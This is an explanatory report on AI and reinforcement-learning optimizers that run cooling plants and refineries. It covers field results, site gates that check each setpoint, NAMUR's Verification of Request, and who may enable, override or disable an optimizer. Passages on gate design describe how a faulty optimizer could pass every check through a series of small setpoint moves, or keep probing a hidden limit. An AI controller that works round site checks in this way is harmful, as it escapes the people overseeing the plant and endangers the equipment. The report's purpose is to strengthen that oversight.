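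The tests lasted three months at each site, a university plant that cooled several buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. With the optimizer, one site used 9% less energy than with the fixed rules, and the other used 13% less. The optimizer kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

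Trane had tuned its fixed rules while preparing the buildings for the tests, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings over an average plant. They are probably right, but a site with badly tuned rules could get some of those savings by tuning the rules, without giving an outside optimizer any control.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, and smaller when the machines were near full capacity and the optimizer had fewer options. Both tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the 9% and 13% savings are not a reliable guide to a full year in a hot climate. The savings also grew during one of the tests. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model had more data by then, that they had fixed software faults, or that autumn weather allowed larger savings, but they could not separate these effects. The same combination may explain Google's rise from 12% to 30%.

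The figures cover only the chiller plant's energy. Warmer chilled water saves chiller power, but the building's fans may have to move more air to deliver the same cooling, and the optimizer's objective did not include that extra fan energy. Measuring a site's real saving requires metering the fans too.

Even so, the alternating design makes this much stronger evidence than Google's comparison with its own past. Rawat, who was not involved in the work, accepts it as a real field case of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but describes it as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The measurements come from the companies that built the system. These companies could not test which parts of their design produced the savings, because each variant would have needed its own months-long test.

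A different group, from Tsinghua University, a Shanghai AI laboratory and the company Global Data Solutions, later reported similar savings in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data center, their method saved 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. The method is "offline", meaning it learns from existing records rather than from trials on the live plant. This suggests that a site can refuse daily exploration and still save energy, at least where the plant's records contain enough variety.

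### The refinery route: practice in simulation, run on site

A bad trial in a refinery can spoil a batch of product or upset several connected units. Imubit says the term "closed loop AI" used to frighten energy and chemical companies. Some tried advisory mode instead, but operators could not keep adjusting dozens of setpoints every few minutes, much as Google's operators had found. Imubit says this led to the present approach, in which the trained controller runs on site.

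The most detailed published case comes from Big West Oil, which runs a refinery in North Salt Lake, Utah, that can process 36,000 barrels a day. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) describes a method with three stages. The first produces "inferentials", continuous estimates of qualities that the refinery otherwise learns only from occasional laboratory samples. In the second, a neural network trained on the plant's history simulates the process. In the third, a reinforcement learning controller trains in that simulator, through hundreds of thousands of runs according to Legrande and McCloud.

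The trained controller then exists in two copies. One runs at the refinery and connects to the DCS or to the advanced process control (APC) layer, software that coordinates many control loops at once. Big West's engineers use the other copy, in the cloud, to test ideas. The on-site copy is completely isolated from the cloud training system, so it keeps running if the internet connection fails.

*AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes a model that uses the last one or two hours of plant data to predict what comes next, and a controller that issues new setpoints every few minutes. The controller optimizes for an economic goal, such as profit margin or energy use, within safety and equipment limits. Tan, who works for Imubit, argues that APC usually treats effects as proportional to their causes, which is a poor approximation for a reactor with an aging catalyst.

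Training in a simulator avoids daily trials on the plant, but it makes the controller dependent on the simulator's accuracy. Su and colleagues note that errors in a simulated system can lead to unsafe actions in the real one. A network trained on plant history is least reliable in conditions that rarely occurred in the plant, and a controller trained over hundreds of thousands of runs is likely to find any place where the simulator's predictions are too optimistic. As a safeguard, the site's team can see what the controller would have done in past periods and check its behavior before closing the loop, according to Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control*. An experienced engineer will catch moves that look odd, but past data cannot show how the plant would have responded to moves that nobody made.

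Refineries have the same data problem as the cooling developers. Legrande and McCloud recommend many years of records in which the setpoints changed. Big West had compressed its stored data in a way that would have hidden relationships in the data, so it had to change how it kept records before the project could go ahead.

### Big West's debutanizer

The first application was a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates gasoline from lighter products. It handles part of the output of the refinery's catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into more valuable fuels. The column was too small for its job and often flooded, meaning that liquid built up inside it and ruined the separation. Operators therefore ran it cautiously, each in their own way, which limited the cracker.

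The controller adjusted the heat going in at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top. Legrande and McCloud explain that Big West started with this column because the staff, who were new to the technology, could follow what the controller was doing. The column's performance improved noticeably within a day or two. Throughput rose by 2%, and more of the product went into gasoline.

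The refinery used a second controller for diesel. It had been keeping the fuel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapor can ignite, 5 to 10°F above the required minimum, partly because it did not trust its measurements. Legrande and McCloud report that steadier operation and a continuous estimate of the flash point let the refinery cut that margin by about 4 to 5°F. A smaller margin lets it sell more of each barrel as diesel.

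Legrande works for Big West and McCloud for Imubit, so the vendor co-wrote the account. It gives no comparison period or margin of error for the 2%. The debutanizer was also easy to improve on, because results had varied with the operator, and any steady automatic control might have done better. The cooling optimizer, by contrast, had to beat fixed rules that Trane had just tuned. The Big West case is still credible evidence that a refinery let such a controller run in closed loop and was satisfied enough to extend it.

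Imubit's own totals are harder to interpret. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) reported the company's claim of more than 90 closed-loop applications and an extra margin of $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel for refiners. By December 2026, Imubit's *Customers and results* listed more than 100 controllers but only $0.25 a barrel. Imubit does not explain the lower figure, which could come from a wider range of customers or a different way of counting. At a refinery the size of Big West's, running at full capacity, $0.25 a barrel would be worth about $3.3 million a year.

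The same page names two European refiners, MOL Group and Preem. MOL runs the software in closed loop on a catalytic cracker and presented its experience in October 2026. Preem began working with Imubit in 2025 on a cracker in Sweden. Imubit gives the aim of each project but no measured results. Its most specific refinery figures come from anonymous customers. One is a gain of $2 million to $4 million a year for each hydrocracker, a high-pressure unit that breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen. No independent evaluation of these controllers appears to be public, so a refinery considering one should negotiate a trial with alternating periods like those in the Trane tests.

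### Yokogawa at ENEOS Materials

The longest public record of a learned controller in a chemical plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient in its synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the company picked this task because its conventional controls had not solved it, and that it did not change the loops that already worked.

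The equipment maker Yokogawa supplied the algorithm, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. As at Big West, the controller was trained in a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the DCS. Six months in advisory mode was practical because there were only two valves, which the operators were already adjusting by hand. Checking dozens of setpoints this way would have been much harder.

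In January and February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The operators were nervous at first because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it. After almost a year of further testing, the companies announced that the plant would officially adopt the system (Yokogawa, 2023).

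This controller moves valves directly, while Imubit's software and the cooling optimizers choose targets for other controllers to hold. Its algorithm can also run on computers at the plant, called edge controllers, for which Yokogawa sells it as a service. Yokogawa does not state where the Yokkaichi system computes, so the case is better evidence of how well a learned controller lasts than of how well a cloud connection works.

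ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the baseline is the steam the plant previously used to hold the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the steam the column uses. It is also unclear how well the model handled changes to the plant. In the announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but it later described a new, more stable version that started after the shutdown in 2022. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked and the new one worked better, but a buyer should ask how often the vendor has had to replace the model.

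Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that by 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. Sakura said this at Yokogawa's own user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Even so, the customer kept the controller running through several years of production, which is more persuasive than the percentage.

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes how the controllers again moved from a simulator to the real plant, this time in three phases, and were connected to the existing Yokogawa control system to use its safety functions. Cook (2025) reports that the plant has since used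 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project.

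## What the site's own controls check before they accept a setpoint

A remote optimizer sends setpoints to the plant as messages, and the local control system should check each one before applying it. This check, called the site gate, is the site's last automatic chance to stop a bad setpoint before the equipment responds. It doesn't depend on how the optimizer chose the setpoint.

### One message through the gate

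Suppose a chiller plant is running three condenser water pumps at a total flow of 4,800 gallons a minute. The optimizer then sends one message that raises the flow target to 5,000 and cuts the number of pumps to one. At one of the plants Luo and colleagues describe, both settings would be within the published ranges of 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute and one to three pumps.

The pumps' capacity is not public. This example assumes 1,800 gallons a minute each, so that three pumps together just reach the top of the range. The limits on age and rate of change are also invented.

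| Check | What the gate compares | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The sender's identity and permissions with the site's list | Pass: the optimizer may set condenser flow and pump numbers |
| Freshness | The message's age with a limit of two minutes | Pass: it is 40 seconds old |
| Range | Each setting with its own minimum and maximum | Pass: both are within range |
| Rate of change | The new flow target with the present flow, allowing a change of 500 gallons a minute | Pass: the change is 200 |
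| Combination and plant state | The flow target with what the requested pumps can deliver | Fail: one pump delivers 1,800, not 5,000 |

The sender check blocks unknown senders and limits what a known sender may change, so an optimizer with permission to set water temperatures cannot open a drain valve. The freshness check rejects delayed messages meant for conditions that no longer exist. The rate check prevents jumps that the control loops would have difficulty following.

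Only the combination check catches this fault, and it is the hardest to write because it requires knowledge of the particular plant. Without it, the one remaining pump would run at full speed and deliver little more than a third of the target. A real pump running alone usually moves somewhat more than its share of the joint flow, but not nearly three times as much. The chillers would get rid of less heat, their refrigerant pressure would rise, and they might trip. In the real plant, the optimizer's own limits may well have ruled this pair out, but the published ranges alone do not.

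Whether the gate should accept a setpoint also depends on which equipment is working that day. Three pumps could deliver 5,000 gallons a minute, but if one were out for repair, the other two could deliver only 3,600. The gate therefore needs live equipment data as well as a list of fixed limits.

Range and rate checks are common enough that NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, covers them in its published recommendation NE 194, on connecting outside optimization software to a control system. The abstract lists adjustable limits on values, on gradients (how fast a value changes) and on "freeze times", which presumably means how long a value may stay unchanged before the system treats it as stuck. These checks apply to plant data as well as incoming setpoints. The abstract mentions no check on combinations of values, so a site should expect to write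 its own.

### Google's two layers

Google's data centers checked each command twice, first in the cloud and then in the local control system. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification. Each layer had its own list of limits, and the data center operators defined the cloud list.

The second check is useful even if the two lists are similar. The cloud could skip its own check because of a software fault or use an outdated list, or the command could be altered on the way. The local system can also use current readings, while the cloud works from a snapshot that is slightly old by the time the command arrives.

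Two-layer verification is one of eight safety mechanisms in Google's announcement. Several others deal with problems after a command takes effect. For example, the system continuously monitors whether the plant is within its limits and automatically switches to a neutral state if the AI violates a limit. Google needed both kinds of mechanism because a command can pass every check and still cause problems. The announcement does not give the limits in either layer or the number of commands the local system refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much the second check added.

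### When the BMS changes a command

A gate can also alter a command, as the BMS in the Trane experiments could. In the pump example, it could lower the flow target to 1,800 gallons a minute or start all three pumps. Altering a command can be better than refusing it, since a refusal keeps the old targets, which may no longer fit the conditions. But if the gate doesn't report the change, the optimizer gets a false record of what its action did.

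If the gate lowers the flow target for one pump from 5,000 to 1,800 gallons a minute without reporting the change, the optimizer records the 5,000 it requested alongside the plant's power draw at 1,800. At the next daily retraining, the networks learn that a high flow through one pump takes little energy. The optimizer then sends more such requests, the gate cuts each one, and the new records reinforce the error.

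The harm from silent changes to a request depends on how consistently the BMS makes them. Luo and colleagues treat the BMS's checks as part of the environment that the optimizer learns about, along with the chillers and the weather. A model trained this way can predict the result of a request fairly well, even when it is wrong about the reason, as long as the BMS always alters the request in the same way. If the equipment maker rewrites that part of the BMS program, the predictions can fail at once, and the optimizer's data will not show why. Silent changes also make faults harder to find. An engineer who sees that predicted power barely rises with flow will probably suspect the model before the BMS's checks.

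For every setting, the gate should report the value requested, the value applied and the reason for any difference. The vendor should then train the model on the values applied. Luo and colleagues mention no such report from the BMS, although the plant's flow and temperature readings would have given some clues about which values were applied.

### NAMUR's return path into core control

Two NAMUR recommendations give process plants a more formal model for the gate. One of them, NE 175, dates from July 2020, according to NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures*. It separates a plant's software into three domains. The first, core process control, contains the DCS and the instruments that run the plant. The second is for monitoring and optimizing that one plant, and the plant owner controls it. The third, central domain can serve several plants and may be in a cloud.

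Data leaves core control through a one-way connection, and NAMUR set the security requirements for that connection in another recommendation (NAMUR, *NE 177 is newly published*, 2021). This separation lets companies add new software without changing the controls that keep the plant running.

NE 178, which NAMUR published in March 2025, adds a controlled way back called Verification of Request. Outside software may only request a change, and the plant's side decides whether to make it. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, describe a laboratory version that follows the recommendation's six steps:

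1. **Authentication and authorization:** The system establishes who sent the request and whether that sender may ask for this change.
2. **Request verification:** It checks that the request is complete and its inputs are valid.
3. **Mapping:** It works out which of the plant's internal settings would have to change.
4. **Propagation:** It holds the request in a queue, ordered by priority, until the next stage is ready for it.
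5. **Acceptance:** It checks whether the equipment is ready for the change.
6. **Mapping verification:** It calculates the new values and checks that they are plausible.

The system rejects a request that fails any step. If a request covers several settings, the system makes all the changes or none. This rule suits an optimizer like the one in the Trane experiments, which scored its 12 settings as a set. Applying only 11 of them would create a combination that nobody had evaluated.

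Mapping also gives the site a list of permitted kinds of change. In the laboratory version, the sender asks for a "motor speed configuration" on a named unit, and the system looks up the matching internal setting, so the sender doesn't need to know how the plant's controls are organized. If the site has written no rule for that kind of change, the request fails.

*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, by Pakala and Diedrich, is based on a draft of NE 178 and shows why the last step needs live plant data. In their example, outside software sends a request to close the valve that feeds a water tank. A range check would never reject this request, because "closed" is always a valid valve position. Their system rejects it if the water is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels, because the supply may not come back.

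### What the laboratory tests showed

Zhao and colleagues ran eight tests. In the one with a valid request, the system set a stirring motor to 700 revolutions a minute. The other seven covered an unknown user, a user without permission, a request with no description, a change with no mapping rule, an empty queue, the absence of a key staff member, and an out-of-range value. The system responded correctly in all eight tests, but people triggered the requests by hand, and the link to a cloud optimizer was still unfinished. The tests show that one small industrial computer can carry out all six steps, but not how well it would handle an optimizer's 288 messages a day.

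The paper's sample rules require each request to include a description, a priority, a parameter and a new value, but they set no maximum age. The sample request has a creation time of 19:00:00, and the system received it more than 13 minutes later. That does no harm in a demonstration, where someone may have typed a round number. In that time, though, an optimizer that acts every five minutes would have sent two newer sets of targets.

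The queue makes this gap more serious because Zhao and colleagues designed it to keep requests through a power cut. Relative changes are especially risky because the system calculates them from the value at the time of execution. Suppose the optimizer asks for 30% more than a flow of 1,000, and an operator raises the flow to 1,300 while the request waits. Executing the request then raises the flow to 1,690. A site that adopts these steps for an optimizer should give every request an expiry time and require absolute values.

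NE 178 also limits what the sender learns. According to a summary from the trade fair Valve World Expo, the feedback gives the status of a request without revealing internal information about the plant. In the laboratory tests, the sender of the out-of-range value learned only that the request had failed mapping verification. This protects the plant's know-how, but an optimizer could keep requesting values beyond the same limit. The site could prevent this by disclosing only the limits on the settings the optimizer is allowed to change.

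### Which requests a person must confirm

The public descriptions of NE 178 do not name any request that a person must confirm. The draft that Pakala and Diedrich used calls for efforts to automate acceptance and keep people out of it. But if a change needs someone at the plant to watch it and that person is absent, the system refuses the request. Zhao and colleagues include the same condition in their sample rules, which also require the equipment to be available, idle and free of warnings.

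A person who is present may not have read the request, so their presence doesn't amount to approval. A site that wants approval for certain changes, such as starting a chiller or changing the feed to a refinery unit, must add that rule itself. The site should probably require approval only for rare and consequential changes, because an operator who must confirm something every five minutes will soon stop reading the requests.

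Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes three early demonstrations by the company, in 2017 and 2018, that left every decision to people. Software outside core control analyzed data from valves, flow meters and acidity sensors, then sent its findings back to the control system, which displayed them as guidance on the operators' screens.

### How far companies have implemented it

Progress since then has been slow. Yokogawa wrote after the demonstrations that no commercial system yet covered the whole loop, including the return path. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI promised in *MTP and NOA* (2021) that NE 178 would follow soon, but it took more than three years. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues wrote that industry had not yet fully implemented the mechanism, although they named ABB and Emerson as suppliers with proprietary versions.

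Work on a common technical standard is under way. Weber's *NOA Cooperation Kicks Off* describes a plan by NAMUR, the manufacturers' association ZVEI and the standards body PROFIBUS & PROFINET International to build a pilot plant, write test scenarios and later certify products. ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim* reports that a joint working group first met in December 2025 to plan specifications and test strategies for 2026. That month, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) invited members to join a new group on Verification of Request.

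A site that wants such a gate now will probably have to specify the six steps in its contract and test them itself, because a supplier's label is not enough. In their 2021 report, NAMUR and its partners warned about products whose only evidence of compliance was an "NOA-inside" sticker, as happened at a 2018 trade show.

### How far a gate protects the plant

Even with a good gate in place, the optimizer's quality affects safety as well as savings, because the gate checks each command only when it arrives. It does not catch the optimizer's failure to send a needed target, or a target that was acceptable on arrival but stays in force too long.

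A series of commands can also cause harm even if each one is acceptable. Suppose the gate allows chilled-water targets up to 52°F and changes of half a degree every five minutes. A faulty optimizer could move the target from 44°F to 52°F in 80 minutes without failing a single check. To catch this, the site has to monitor the water and the rooms as well as the commands.

The gate also checks only for hazards that someone has written down, and site staff seldom have a complete list ready. The sample rules from Zhao and colleagues limit a stirring motor to 2,000 revolutions a minute but set no minimum, so a request for zero would pass that check. In some chemical reactors, a stopped stirrer is more dangerous than a fast one. Another sample rule refers to keeping two materials in a ratio of 1:3, but the limits apply to each feed pump's power separately. These rules are only illustrations, but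 a working plant's rules could easily have similar omissions.

Two layers give much less protection if the same people wrote both. A vendor that misunderstands a limit, or enters it in the wrong unit, will probably make the same mistake in the cloud and in the gate. The second copy still catches corrupted messages and some software faults, but not errors of judgment. Google's operators, who knew the plant, defined the cloud's list. Where one supplier provides both the optimizer and the BMS, the site's own engineers should write the gate's limits, or at least derive them separately from the equipment manuals. If the vendor can also change those limits remotely, the gate offers little protection against the vendor's mistakes.

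The width of the limits is a harder problem, because an optimizer saves energy by using settings that the old rules did not. In the Trane experiments, for example, a chiller sensor misread the temperature, so the right setpoint for 45°F water was 47°F. A gate that capped the setpoint at 45°F would have wasted energy by making the water colder than the plant needed. Raising the cap to the published maximum of 52°F would have let the 47°F setpoint through, but would also have let it through after a recalibration had made it too warm.

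Limits that change with conditions can ease this conflict. In the Trane experiments, one temperature limit was a formula that combined live measurements with values the facility managers chose. A gate could likewise allow warm water on a cool night and block it on a hot afternoon. But such a gate is more complicated, can contain errors of its own, and depends on more sensors.

A site can start with narrow limits and widen them with experience. Google planned to do this as its technology matured, according to Gamble and Gao. The plan is reasonable for a cooling system, where a later command can usually reverse a poor setting in time. But experience inside narrow limits is weak evidence about what happens outside them, where the model has little or no data. An uneventful spring is also weak evidence that the same limits will work in a heat wave.

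Luo and colleagues had better grounds for some of their changes. They found several cases where the plant, under its fixed rules, had operated at settings that the optimizer's limits forbade, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. There were already records of how the plant behaved at those settings. Widening a limit to allow settings the plant has never used is an experiment. The site can treat it as one by having staff watch the plant and setting a date on which the old limit returns unless the results support the new one.

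## Who can switch the optimizer on, overrule it and switch it off

Staff who watch the plant can protect it only if they have the authority and the means to step in. A vendor's promise that the site stays "in control" can refer to any of five powers:

- to enable the optimizer, so that its setpoints take effect at all
- to approve or reject each set of setpoints before it takes effect
- to override one setpoint while the optimizer keeps choosing the others
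- to disable the optimizer, so that the plant's own rules or its operators take over
- to re-enable it after a stop

The same switch may turn the optimizer on for the first time and restart it after a stop. The parties usually prepare for a first start over weeks, but after a stop, something may still be wrong with the plant or the software, and the people who most want the savings back may not know what it is.

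### Who holds each power

The table compares three arrangements. "Not public" means that the companies have not published a rule, although they may well have one.

| Power | Google's data centers, 2018 | DeepMind, Google and Trane | Imubit in refineries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable | Not public | Trane | Not public |
| Approve each action | Nobody; operators did this in the earlier advisory system | Nobody | Nobody in closed loop |
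| Override one setpoint | Data center operators, apparently | Not public for people; the BMS could alter settings automatically | Operators, indirectly, by changing limits |
| Disable | Data center operators, at any time | The optimizer's developers or Trane, at any time | Not public |
| Re-enable | Not public | Trane only | Not public |

Gamble and Gao write in their announcement that operators at Google could leave AI control at any time and that a human override took precedence over any AI action. They do not specify whether an operator could replace a single setpoint and leave the rest to the AI, or who could restart the AI after an operator stopped it. These gaps matter less inside one company, where managers can settle disputes.

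### The switch in the Trane trials

Luo and colleagues give the most exact public rule for switching the optimizer on and off. By default, Trane's fixed rules ran the plant. Once the optimizer was ready, it began sending recommendations, but they had no effect until the BMS operator flipped a switch to enable AI control. Either the optimizer's developers or Trane could then disable AI control by hand if they were uncomfortable with the recommendations. Only Trane could restore it, by flipping the switch again.

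This rule makes stopping the optimizer easier than starting it, which is sensible because a mistaken start can do much more damage than a mistaken stop. Suppose a plant draws 400 kilowatts on average under an optimizer that saves 9%, the smaller of the two trial results. A needless day on the fixed rules would use about 950 extra kilowatt-hours, which cost $114 at 12 cents each. Restarting the optimizer with the original fault still present could wreck a compressor. One worried person should therefore be enough to stop the optimizer, even if that person is often wrong.

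Whoever restarts the optimizer should know the state of the equipment. A developer in another city cannot see that a technician has just opened a chiller for repair. Maintenance workers apply the same principle when they padlock a machine's power switch and keep the key.

Under the rule, the developers also could not resume control until another company agreed. Without that check, they could have stopped and restarted the optimizer repeatedly while looking for a fault, and each change of controller disturbs the plant.

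Luo and colleagues do not list the building's owner or the facility managers among those who could disable the optimizer. The managers had helped write the limits beforehand, and a serious enough violation ejected the optimizer automatically. But a manager who disliked what the optimizer was doing at a given moment would presumably have had to call Trane. Trane probably answered quickly during a trial that three companies were watching closely, whereas a customer of a commercial service may get a slower response at night.

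Trane was a fairly good choice to control the switch in those trials because, although it had a stake in the project's success, it knew the equipment and had not developed the optimizer. Now that Trane also sells its own optimizer, a customer that copied the rule could give one company every power in the table. A safer commercial contract would let the site, the vendor and the equipment maker each stop the optimizer, but allow only the site to restart it. A cautious site might then leave the optimizer off for weeks because nobody wants to take responsibility for restarting it. A deadline for reviewing each stop would reduce that risk without letting the vendor restart the optimizer.

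### Changing limits in a refinery

Imubit's customers work with the optimizer through a control room application called the Operations Center. According to Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*, which promises "full operator controllability", operators can change the controller's constraints and move limits. Engineers can change the control priorities and the ranges that apply to the operators' constraints.

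A constraint might be the highest temperature allowed at the top of a distillation column, and a move limit is ordinarily the largest change the controller may make in one step. If engineers allowed operators to set that temperature constraint anywhere from 240 to 255°F, an operator could lower it from 250 to 245°F during a cooling problem but could not raise it to 260°F. The control priorities presumably determine which aim the controller relaxes when it cannot meet them all. This division of authority is sensible because the operator can respond to the day's conditions but cannot remove a limit that the engineers consider essential.

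Changing a limit has an advantage over replacing a setpoint by hand, because the optimizer can recalculate all its settings around the new limit. When an optimizer chooses its settings as a set and an operator replaces one by hand, the others are still based on the old value. The next message would also overwrite the operator's value within five minutes unless the local control system held it.

However, this method depends on the optimizer working properly. If its software is failing to apply a limit or has frozen, a new limit may have no effect, and the operator needs an off switch in the DCS. Refineries can normally switch off their older advanced process control this way, and Imubit's controller connects to the same systems, so such a switch probably exists. But Imubit's description does not specify who can take the controller out of closed loop or who can put it back, so a refinery should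 specify both in the contract.

Operators can also in effect switch the controller off by narrowing its limits until it can change almost nothing. The controller would still count as running, so a manager who looks only at hours in closed loop would miss this. A report on the optimizer's use should therefore include how often its settings are at limits that operators have tightened.

The application displays the controller's current and projected moves, so operators can object before a move happens. People outside the control room can run simulations in the cloud on the plant's data, but Imubit states that no data ever passes into the control network. If so, the vendor's engineers cannot use this tool to overrule the refinery's operators. If they see a controller going wrong, they cannot use the tool to stop it and would have to phone the refinery.

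### Approving 3,456 values a day

It is hard for a person to review every action properly when the optimizer acts every few minutes. An optimizer that sends a set of 12 values every five minutes sends 288 sets a day, or 3,456 values. An operator who spent two minutes on each set would need 9.6 hours a day for approvals. Spending the full five minutes would allow 25 seconds for each value and leave no time for other work.

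The real burden would be somewhat smaller. Many values barely change from one cycle to the next, and some apply only in cold weather, so a well-designed screen could show only the changes. But the operator would still have to judge the whole set to catch combinations like the high flow target with only one pump.

Requiring approval also delays new settings. If the review takes four minutes, the plant receives settings chosen for conditions at least four minutes old, just before the next set is due. If the operator is called away, the last approved settings stay in force while conditions change, so a site that requires approval needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

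A careful reviewer can also reject a good action. In the Trane trials, a 47°F setpoint compensated for an inaccurate chiller sensor, but it would have looked like a breach of the 45°F limit. To judge it correctly, the reviewer would have had to know whether anyone had recalibrated the sensor.

Google's operators found even their advisory system too laborious, but Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned new practices from its recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment rather than less. Advisory mode can therefore serve as a training period, even where it is impractical to use permanently.

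By contrast, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. They cite safety and delays in data transmission, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The advice is voluntary, and its definition of operational technology includes building management systems as well as industrial controls.

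The agencies advise operators to limit this rather than forbid it, and they do not ask for approval of every setpoint. Where AI is actively changing control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of plant state to determine when a person steps in. A cooling optimizer could follow this advice by running in closed loop within narrow limits and requiring a person's approval to go beyond them.

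Operator approval also suits chiller starts and stops. Under the two-hour limit in the Trane trials, each chiller could switch at most about 12 times a day, so a plant with three would generate at most about 36 requests a day, and usually far fewer. An operator can review that many properly. The developers in those trials also treated this choice separately, leaving it to engineers' rules.

For a slow cooling system with a tested off switch, it is a better use of people to run the optimizer in closed loop with a few approval points than to have them approve every change. The case for closed loop is weaker in a refinery, where a bad change can do damage before anyone reverses it. Approving every change there is most practical when the optimizer controls only a few settings, like the two valves at Yokkaichi.

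### Xcel's locked thermostats

In one well-documented case, people lost their usual ability to override their home thermostats. In August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked smart thermostats across Colorado for several hours on a day when temperatures reached the 90s Fahrenheit. Xcel confirmed that 22,000 customers were locked out, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts the Colorado membership of Xcel's thermostat program at 22,190, so the lock appears to have covered nearly everyone in it.

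These customers had joined AC Rewards, a program that let Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days to reduce demand on the grid. They received $100 for joining and $25 a year. They could normally cancel an adjustment, but not that day, when a power plant unit was out of service and air conditioners were running hard. It was the first such lock in the program's six years. One resident, Tony Talarico, told Denver7 that his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F and displayed a message about an energy emergency. On social media, some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F.

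Xcel had reserved the right to do this. According to 9NEWS, the company explained on its website that customers could opt out of adjustments at any time, except that on rare occasions a system emergency could trigger one they could not override. Xcel Energy's *Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers*, which covers the same program in another state, gives a fuller version of the term. It separates "Voluntary Events", which customers can leave, from "Mandatory Events", which they cannot. In Minnesota, Xcel may call a mandatory event only after the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's procedures produce a Level 2 alert, meaning a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected energy needs. The trigger in Colorado may have been different.

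Talarico had not known that a lock was possible. Every override had worked for six summers, so customers had little reason to look for the exception. A site's operators can make the same mistake with a vendor if they learn what they can do from daily experience and never read the contract.

It is less clear what changed afterwards. About a week later, Xcel vice president Emmett Romine told Denver7 that the company might use such programs more if the heat continued, and agreed that it should look for ways to communicate better with customers. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), a November report on its energy-saving programs, reported more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants that year but did not mention the lock or any change in the override terms.

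Xcel Energy now promises on an undated enrollment page that customers can "opt out of any event, any time". But according to a Google page for Nest thermostat owners, Xcel can still call "critical" events. Customers can stop participating by changing the temperature, but the Google page doesn't specify whether this works during a critical event. Xcel may have changed the contract to give up the lock, or its enrollment page may omit the exception.

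A serious argument for the lock was that if everyone could opt out during a grid emergency, the program might fail when the grid needed it. A wider blackout would also leave people without cooling. A vendor that runs a chiller plant to save the owner money has no comparable reason to deny the owner a veto.

A plant owner can usually negotiate terms, while a household accepts standard ones, which Xcel could change at any time in Minnesota. A plant also has trained staff and, if it is well designed, a working set of local rules to fall back on. Switching the optimizer off is a useful way for a site to overrule it only if something acceptable takes over. Talarico could have cut the power to the air conditioner, but that would have made the house hotter.

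Customers overrode Xcel's commands through the same connected thermostat that received them, so the company could remove the override remotely. Under the Minnesota terms, for the first two years Xcel also owned the thermostats it had installed free of charge. A plant would be in a similar position if its only "disable AI" button were on a web page hosted by the vendor.

### What makes a veto real

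An operator must first be able to see that the optimizer has acted. Lisa Bledsoe, another Xcel customer, paid $99 for a repair visit when the house reached 80°F, and the technician found nothing wrong. Bledsoe had joined an older Xcel program a decade earlier and later realized that it might have been switching the air conditioner off, according to Denver7. The City of Seattle emails participants in its thermostat pilot before each event to tell them how to opt out. In a plant, the control screen should show which setpoints came from the optimizer, so that an operator does not waste time looking for a mechanical fault.

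The operator also needs enough time to act. If a faulty optimizer raises the chilled-water target by half a degree every five minutes, someone who checks once an hour may find it six degrees too high. An hourly check may be enough for an office building but far too infrequent for a server hall. The site should compare how long its staff take to notice and respond with how long the equipment or rooms can tolerate a bad setpoint. If staff take longer, the site needs an automatic limit, because they can't be relied on to overrule the optimizer in time.

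Having time to overrule the optimizer helps little if the operator cannot judge its action. CISA and its partner agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. They recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

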